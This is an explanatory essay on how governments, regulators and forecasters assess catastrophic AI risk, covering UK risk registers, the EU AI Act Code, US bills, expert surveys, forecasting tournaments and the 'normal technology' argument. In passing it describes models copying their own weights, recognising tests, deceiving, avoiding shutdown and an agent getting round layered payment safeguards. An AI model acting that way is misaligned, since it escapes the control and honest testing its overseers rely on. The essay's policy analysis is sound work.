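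The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the likelihood of a pandemic at 5–25%, the second-highest level, and its impact as catastrophic. The scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, which would be nearly 35 million of about 69 million people. A hospital manager can use this figure to estimate how many beds, nurses and oxygen cylinders would be needed.

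The scoring period is short, at two years for deliberate attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards in the 2023 edition. A danger that might arrive in 2036 would count for little under either period, however severe it was.

The UK government published the latest edition of its National Risk Register on 14 July 2026, adding seven risks, including interference in British democracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new scenarios also include a mass IT failure and cyberattacks on water, police systems and digital infrastructure. According to Defence Online (2026), AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. AI therefore features in the 2026 register mainly as something that makes human attackers more dangerous. None of the additions described in these accounts involves an AI system that has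 escaped control.

### AI as a chronic risk

AI's place in the register has been uncertain for some time. In 2023 the Cabinet Office warned that advances in AI could spread harmful misinformation or make the economy less competitive, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. Neither danger would start on a particular date, as an emergency does, and the government later moved AI to a new document for such dangers.

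The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term pressures, from climate change to skills shortages. It has no likelihood scores because, officials explain, chronic risks are "systemic and enduring", which makes the usual scoring by probability and impact less effective. Officials based the analysis on published evidence, workshops about the future and a map of how the risks affect one another. The government did not replace the analysis when it updated the register in 2026, and it plans a new edition before the current Parliament ends.

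The four-page entry on AI focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, fraud, sexual images of children, disinformation, lost jobs and a shrinking tax base, and warns that countries might enter an AI arms race. It links AI to cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It notes that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but doesn't mention loss of control.

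Part of the entry was out of date when it appeared. Citing a 2023 review, it states that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would mean growth of 8 to 16 times a year. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated growth of four to five times a year for leading models. The difference matters to anyone using the analysis to judge how long Britain has to prepare.

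Officials suggest that organisations can write their own scenarios by combining several chronic risks and imagining the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years or more. Their example combines AI, cybercrime and skills shortages. In it, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays, and firms can't hire enough specialists to defend themselves. The exercise is useful for a company, but different organisations will imagine different disasters, and their plans may not fit together.

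In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister. He did not promise to include them, but said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department keeps its own register of AI risks to security, defence, the economy and society. In March, according to Parallel Parliament, a science minister answering a related question acknowledged that many experts take loss of control seriously and cited research by the AI Security Institute.

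### What planners lose without a score or a scenario

AI has no likelihood score, so it doesn't appear on the grid that officials use to compare floods, terrorism and pandemics. A minister with £100 million to spend can't tell from the register whether to put more of it into protection against AI failures than into flood walls. But a made-up score could mislead the minister more than having no score.

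The lack of a scenario matters more. If an AI agent spread to rented computers in several countries and started interfering with payments, someone in London would have to decide whether to order data centres to shut down. They would need to know which hospitals depend on those data centres, who has the legal authority to give the order and whom to call abroad. An emergency exercise would reveal gaps in this knowledge whether the chance of such an event was one in 20 or one in 20,000.

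Officials had three understandable reasons for treating AI as a chronic risk. Its effects on jobs and public trust build up over years, like those of an ageing population. Many of its sudden effects, such as cyberattacks, are already in the register, so a separate entry for AI could count the same harm twice. There is also no record from which to calculate the likelihood of losing control of AI. The official explanation gives only the first reason, but the others probably mattered too.

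The lack of a record need not stop officials from estimating a likelihood. The register scores terrorist attacks, which depend on the decisions of people who hide their plans. Officials also wouldn't need a precise figure, because the likelihood levels are wide. In the 2023 edition, the lowest level was anything below 0.2%, and the next ran from 0.2% to 1%. A harder problem is that expert estimates for loss of control over AI differ by much more than one level. Officials could publish the scenario and leave the likelihood blank, or give the range of expert opinion.

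Neither document covers loss of control. A sudden escape by an AI system would be an emergency, but the government has classified AI as a chronic risk, and its analysis of chronic risks leaves loss of control out. A slow transfer of power to machines would fit that analysis well, but the analysis omits that too.

The UK government has done some planning without risk scores. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates scenarios first developed in 2023, is meant to help policymakers prepare for different futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the five scenarios range from slow progress to a rapid take-off, with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". Departments can check whether their plans would work in all five. But the scenarios describe the country's general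 condition in 2030, not the specific failures that emergency planners need to prepare for.

### What the EU requires from companies

The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for much of the work of assessing and managing risk. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines narrowly, must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can add models trained with less computation if they are just as capable.

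The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

A company that signs must write a safety framework and then assess each model. It gathers evidence about how the model could escape control, tests for relevant abilities and tendencies, and works out how they could lead to harm. It must then estimate the probability and severity of that harm, in numbers or words. RAND declined to estimate a probability for AI, and Britain's analysis of chronic risks doesn't give one, so the EU is asking companies for a judgement that government advisers have avoided.

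The company next compares the result with limits it set in advance, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, although the Code allows exceptions, for example when a company can't find qualified evaluators.

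After release, companies must monitor how their models behave and report serious incidents within fixed periods. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to a computer outside the company's control. The copy could keep running during those five days, so this rule is better suited to learning from an escape than to stopping one.

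The legal duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can now demand information, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how willing it is to use them.

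### Criticisms of the EU's approach

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show by other means that it does. Dozens of large European firms, including Airbus, asked the Commission that summer to postpone important parts of the law, arguing that complicated rules would put Europe at a disadvantage.

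The opposite complaint is that companies have too much influence over their own assessments. They choose many of the tests, set the limits and decide whether their models stay within them. A developer competing closely with rivals has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a developer's reasoning, but it needs specialists who understand the newest models, and the companies can pay them far more.

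A more basic problem is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Under the Code, companies should take this into account, but no reliable method of doing so exists yet, so the law can't require one. The probability that a company reports for loss of control will therefore be largely a judgement, as RAND's would have been if it had given one. But the company has to write down its reasoning, and a regulator can compare it with that of its competitors.

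The Act also has gaps. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the World Economic Forum's scenario of an accidental war. It also applies to models that companies place on the EU market, but a developer could keep its most capable model in an American data centre and use it only to build the next one. Many experts would particularly worry about losing control in that situation.

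### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, he warned that the world could be close to the point where AI improves itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

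Burnham's warning is hard to reconcile with his government's published risk assessments. If AI may soon improve itself without human direction, loss of control is no longer only a distant pressure, and emergency planners need a scenario for it. The new committee could request one without waiting for the G20. It could also publish some of the science department's AI risk register so that hospitals, banks and local authorities could plan from the same assumptions.

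An agreement that humans must keep control would also need a test of whether they have it. Nearly every government could sign a general principle without changing what it does. The EU's Code at least gives inspectors specific questions to ask, such as whether people can reliably direct, change and shut down a model. Britain has no comparable law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

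In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how early the government could act. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could stop a dangerous product, but it might come too late if a model causes harm inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other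 people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Willis and colleagues found little data on AI risk and few rigorous models in 2024. Government evaluators could help fill this gap because they would see failed tests and near misses that companies have no duty to publish. FEMA could use these to write realistic scenarios. It is less clear which of the available rules would prevent a disaster, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar consulted 24 American experts for another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026).

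Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow 6- to 23-fold before the evaluators began work.

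## How likely forecasters and AI researchers think catastrophe is

A severity ranking doesn't show how likely a disaster is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites two estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at about one in six in 2020, with AI contributing about 10 points. AI would rank first in both estimates, with roughly 60% of the total risk, even though Ord's total is about three times as high as Metaculus's.

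Ratings of concern have the same limitation. In a 2023 survey, 86% of AI researchers thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which reports the survey, acknowledges that respondents may have considered it especially likely, especially harmful or both. Respondents were also asked directly for the probability of the worst outcomes.

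### The survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation offered payment and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The basic question was how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

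| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the basic question ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. News reports often reduced these results to "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction", which wrongly suggests that researchers agreed.

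The answers in the second row of the table are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. But the people who were asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

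Wording affected other forecasts even more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a real difference of opinion about AI.

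### Did the survey attract worried people?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If enough researchers declined for the same reason, the results would overstate how worried the profession is.

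Katja Grace replies to this and other criticisms in an *FAQ* published by AI Impacts, which runs the survey. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few people quit in protest partway through. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so it is unlikely that committed activists produced the result.

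People who refused to start the survey are harder to count. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. They would make up 8.5% of everyone invited (10% of the 85% who didn't respond). If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled those who took part, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

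People who write "5%" also may not mean one in twenty. In a related study, a group of college graduates gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts points out that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%. Respondents therefore probably meant a substantial risk, but this doesn't show that they had good grounds for answering 5% instead of 1%.

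The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts accepts that respondents may have had mainly disempowerment in mind. A researcher who expects something like gradual disempowerment could answer 20% and still think nobody will die from it.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 figures date from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and many of the respondents may have changed their minds since.

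A larger survey from the summer of 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), instead asked 4,260 researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all named more often. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

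These results are compatible with a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing either and still worry more about fake news, which she sees every day. The 3% figure is the share of people who put existential risk first, and it doesn't measure how likely the rest think it is.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain they are. A weakness of their own survey is its low response rate. The 7.6% they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final data include only 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or 4.3%. In the 2023 survey, 14% of those invited reached the last question.

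The choice of respondents can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard debate on AI risk, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, but this self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey.

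Experts also differ in what they know about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) begins with two computer scientists' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)". Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Only 21% of the AI experts surveyed for the paper had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who already find them plausible may be the ones who study them.

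AI systems can't settle the matter either. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the basic 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models' training text includes published polls on this question, so their agreement probably comes from those polls. Someone who asks a chatbot for its estimate may wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

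### Specialists against generalists

Knowing how AI works doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought specialists together with superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Lancet Commission later relied on. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

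The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate answers, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what others in the tournament would say. This gave people a reason to take the task seriously and understand opposing views, but a group that was collectively wrong could still score well.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. AI specialists gave a median chance of 12% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters about 2%, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For extinction, the median was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

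These medians come from small groups. The journal version of the researcher survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts the 95% confidence interval for the extinction estimate at 0.49–10% for the AI specialists and 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters. The specialists were more worried, but the eight-to-one ratio is only a rough estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's mind. If both sides had simply been weighing evidence, their estimates should have moved closer together as they shared what they knew. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when there is little danger of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the participants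 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

A less critical explanation is that the two groups started from different comparisons. Superforecasters often begin with how frequently similar things have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. A specialist may answer that no earlier technology could make its own plans, so the record of steam engines and nuclear reactors is little help. More facts about current AI systems wouldn't settle whether earlier technologies are a useful guide.

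### Looking for questions that would change minds

The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for the project described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for *cruxes*, here meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

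One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics did not find theoretical arguments convincing but said such a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

Even so, the participants expected the answer to this question to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few more years of evidence will produce agreement, and it leaves governments with the evidence dilemma.

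The two sides were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether people would recover. That is still a very large disagreement for a government planning for the next ten years.

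### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included near-term questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred.

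The table shows the probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did. The figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
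| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on every row of the table. Their median forecast for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years too late, while the specialists' was 2030. The errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four results. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

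Faster AI progress doesn't show that the specialists were also right about extinction. It removes one reason for low estimates, the belief that dangerous systems are a long way off, but a person can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that people will keep control of it. The institute also found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risk, so picking out the best forecasters wouldn't settle the argument.

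Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a survey taken at the start of 2025, mostly of people who follow the field closely. Their combined forecasts for that year were about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three years ahead, let alone 78.

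### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. The panel's forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

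Something similar happened in the April and May 2026 round, when panellists forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

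The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups have raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute asked them to place that effect on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

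On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, whereas the experts expect this by 2030. They also expect artificial general intelligence, defined as outperforming strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, by 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. If expecting slow progress was an important reason for their low estimates of extinction risk in 2022, those estimates should have risen since. The questions in this round can't show whether they have, because the scale measures the size of AI's impact without separating good from bad. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

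Readers can misunderstand even a careful panel's forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, the original announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, would have answered about 25% while thinking the rapid scenario impossible.

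### What 1% and 20% mean for a budget

Planners often multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes. The first is a health programme, and good evidence from earlier programmes suggests it would save 3 million lives. The second would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by a tenth. The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about 10% of humanity.

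If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the AI programme lowers it to 0.9%. That saves 800,000 lives on average (0.1% of 800 million), and the health programme saves nearly four times as many. If the chance is 20%, the AI programme lowers it to 18% and saves 16 million lives on average, more than five times as many as the health programme. This change in the estimate alone should reverse the foundation's decision.

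The two programmes are equally good if the probability of catastrophe is 3.75% (3 million ÷ 80 million). The tournament's superforecasters put it lower, at about 2%, and the AI specialists put it higher, at 12%, so the two groups would give the foundation different advice.

The calculation also assumes that the AI programme reduces the risk by a tenth, and there is even less evidence for that figure than for the probability. If the true reduction were a hundredth, the AI programme would save only 1.6 million lives on average at a probability of 20%, fewer than the health programme. The estimate of the harm matters as much. If it includes all the people who would never be born after an extinction, the AI programme can have the larger expected benefit at almost any probability.

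Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the highest ones largely determine the result. The average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, nearly the same as if the lower estimate were zero, so one alarmed expert can outweigh several calm ones. A median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it doesn't account for how bad things would be if the minority were right.

*The Economics of p(doom)* examines what probability of catastrophe a government acting for everyone's benefit should accept in return for faster economic growth. Answering this still requires judging the risk, but it separates two questions that people often confuse: how large the danger is and how much danger is worth accepting. Several heads of AI companies have estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 10–25% while continuing to build more capable systems. They evidently accept a level of risk that many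 of the people exposed to it might not.

### Whether to use such numbers at all

Critics of these estimates have a strong case. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters must decide for themselves what to compare one with. The respondents are rarely a representative sample, as with the Harvard audience. Forecasters also get no feedback on their accuracy. A meteorologist who says "20% chance of rain" learns the next day whether it rained, and over the years can check whether it rained on a fifth of such days. Nobody can check a single forecast about 2100 this way, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to review the forecasts.

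A probability estimate can also hide how little the person giving it knows. One respondent may answer 5% after months of study and another because it seems like a suitably small number, and researchers record both answers the same way. When a newspaper prints the median, readers may mistake it for a measured frequency.

The main reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. As AI Impacts argues, any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about how large its benefits and dangers will be, and it is better to hear the guesses of many informed people than to rely on the decision-maker's unstated one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly accepts that no objective probability is available but considers experts' subjective estimates useful for setting priorities. The surveys have at least disproved the claim that hardly anyone working on AI takes the danger seriously.

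As this reply says, a decision implies something about probability, but it doesn't imply a precise number. A foundation that chooses the health programme in the example only has to believe that the chance of catastrophe is below 3.75%, whether that means 3% or one in a billion. Often what matters is which side of such a threshold the probability falls on, and for some decisions even the people who disagree most about AI will give the same answer. A safety measure cheap enough to be worthwhile at a probability of 0.5% makes sense to both the superforecasters and the specialists. A measure that is worthwhile only above 5% doesn't make sense to both groups, and its supporters would need better evidence than another survey.

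## The opposing case: AI as a normal technology

Anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at a fraction of a percent needs to explain why people would stay in charge of very capable machines. The most developed explanation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades. Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction mostly object to the debate itself, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor offer a theory of how technology changes society that later evidence can support or undermine.

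### Why change would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things: AI *methods*, such as large language models; *applications*, the products companies build with them; and *adoption*, in which people and organisations change how they work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan split adoption into early use and much slower adaptation.

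| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Discovery of electromagnetism | Language models |
| Applications | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factory owners swap steam boilers for electric generators | Programmers learn which work to hand over |
| Adaptation | Firms redesign factories around the assembly line | Hardly begun |

Narayanan and Kapoor think a better language model would not make organizations adapt to AI much sooner. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing the steam engine. The gains came once they had rearranged the building, the work and the way they hired and trained people, and a better generator would not have made this happen much sooner.

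Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool, sold to hospitals by the software company Epic, helps explain the caution. It was designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

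The harm a mistake can do also limits how fast a system can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because a lost game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Even where mistakes do little harm, many people use AI only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each hour of use about a quarter more productive.

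### Control in many layers

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety depends on an AI system's *power*, its ability to change the world. They accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think a capable system has only as much power as people give it. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that such a system will gain power anyway, so they concentrate on *alignment*, giving it goals that match human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power.

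Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The bank can let the agent pay only approved accounts, halt all payments above a daily total, hold each transfer for a day so that staff can reverse it, and have a simpler program check every invoice. None of these safeguards requires the agent to have good goals. If each one independently missed one bad payment in 20, only one in 160,000 would get past all four (20 × 20 × 20 × 20). An employee doesn't have to approve each payment either. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requirement would either lead the employee to approve payments without really checking them or make the bank too slow to compete.

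The calculation assumes that the four safeguards fail independently. Layered safeguards work well against errors, but much less well against an opponent looking for what the layers have in common. A clever agent might, for example, find the one administrator's account that controls all four.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want control over AI because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars support this view. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the American market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a company's recommendation algorithm harmed anyone. A gradual loss of human influence would be more like the harms of social media than a car crash, so market pressure may be weakest against that danger.

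"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. It compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. It also argues that people are unlikely to put a dangerously literal-minded system in charge of something important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with a factory.

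That argument is persuasive for a system that is merely stupid, but less so for one that behaves well until it has more freedom. The expert panels of 2026 reported that some models can tell a test from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a model, and that better AI also helps them detect deception.

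### Resilience instead of restriction

They recommend *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect restrictions to fail unless governments keep tightening them. Restrictions also leave more people dependent on fewer models. In the 2000s, a single flaw in Microsoft Windows could expose computers all over the world, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could do the same.

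Narayanan and Kapoor argue that releasing open models spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they admit it could unleash a superintelligence if they are wrong. They therefore prioritize measures that help either way, including early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

### Where AI would belong in a ten-year ranking

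Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI in a ten-year risk ranking, but not for the same reasons as people who fear losing control of it. Their list of serious dangers includes inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. Accidents in individual industries also belong on the list. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the social harms matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios, because people and companies can cause these harms just by pursuing their own interests with a stronger tool. A sudden loss of control would be a subject for research, but not a reason to rank AI high.

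They could therefore accept AI's fifth place in the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking, because the category is broad enough to include their concerns, although the Forum also lists some of those concerns separately.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists harms that overlap with the slow route to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh described, but it treats them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so its argument gives no reason to worry less about the accidental war that the Forum describes.

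### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the essay. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and progress then accelerates dramatically. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project and written by the same authors, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor.

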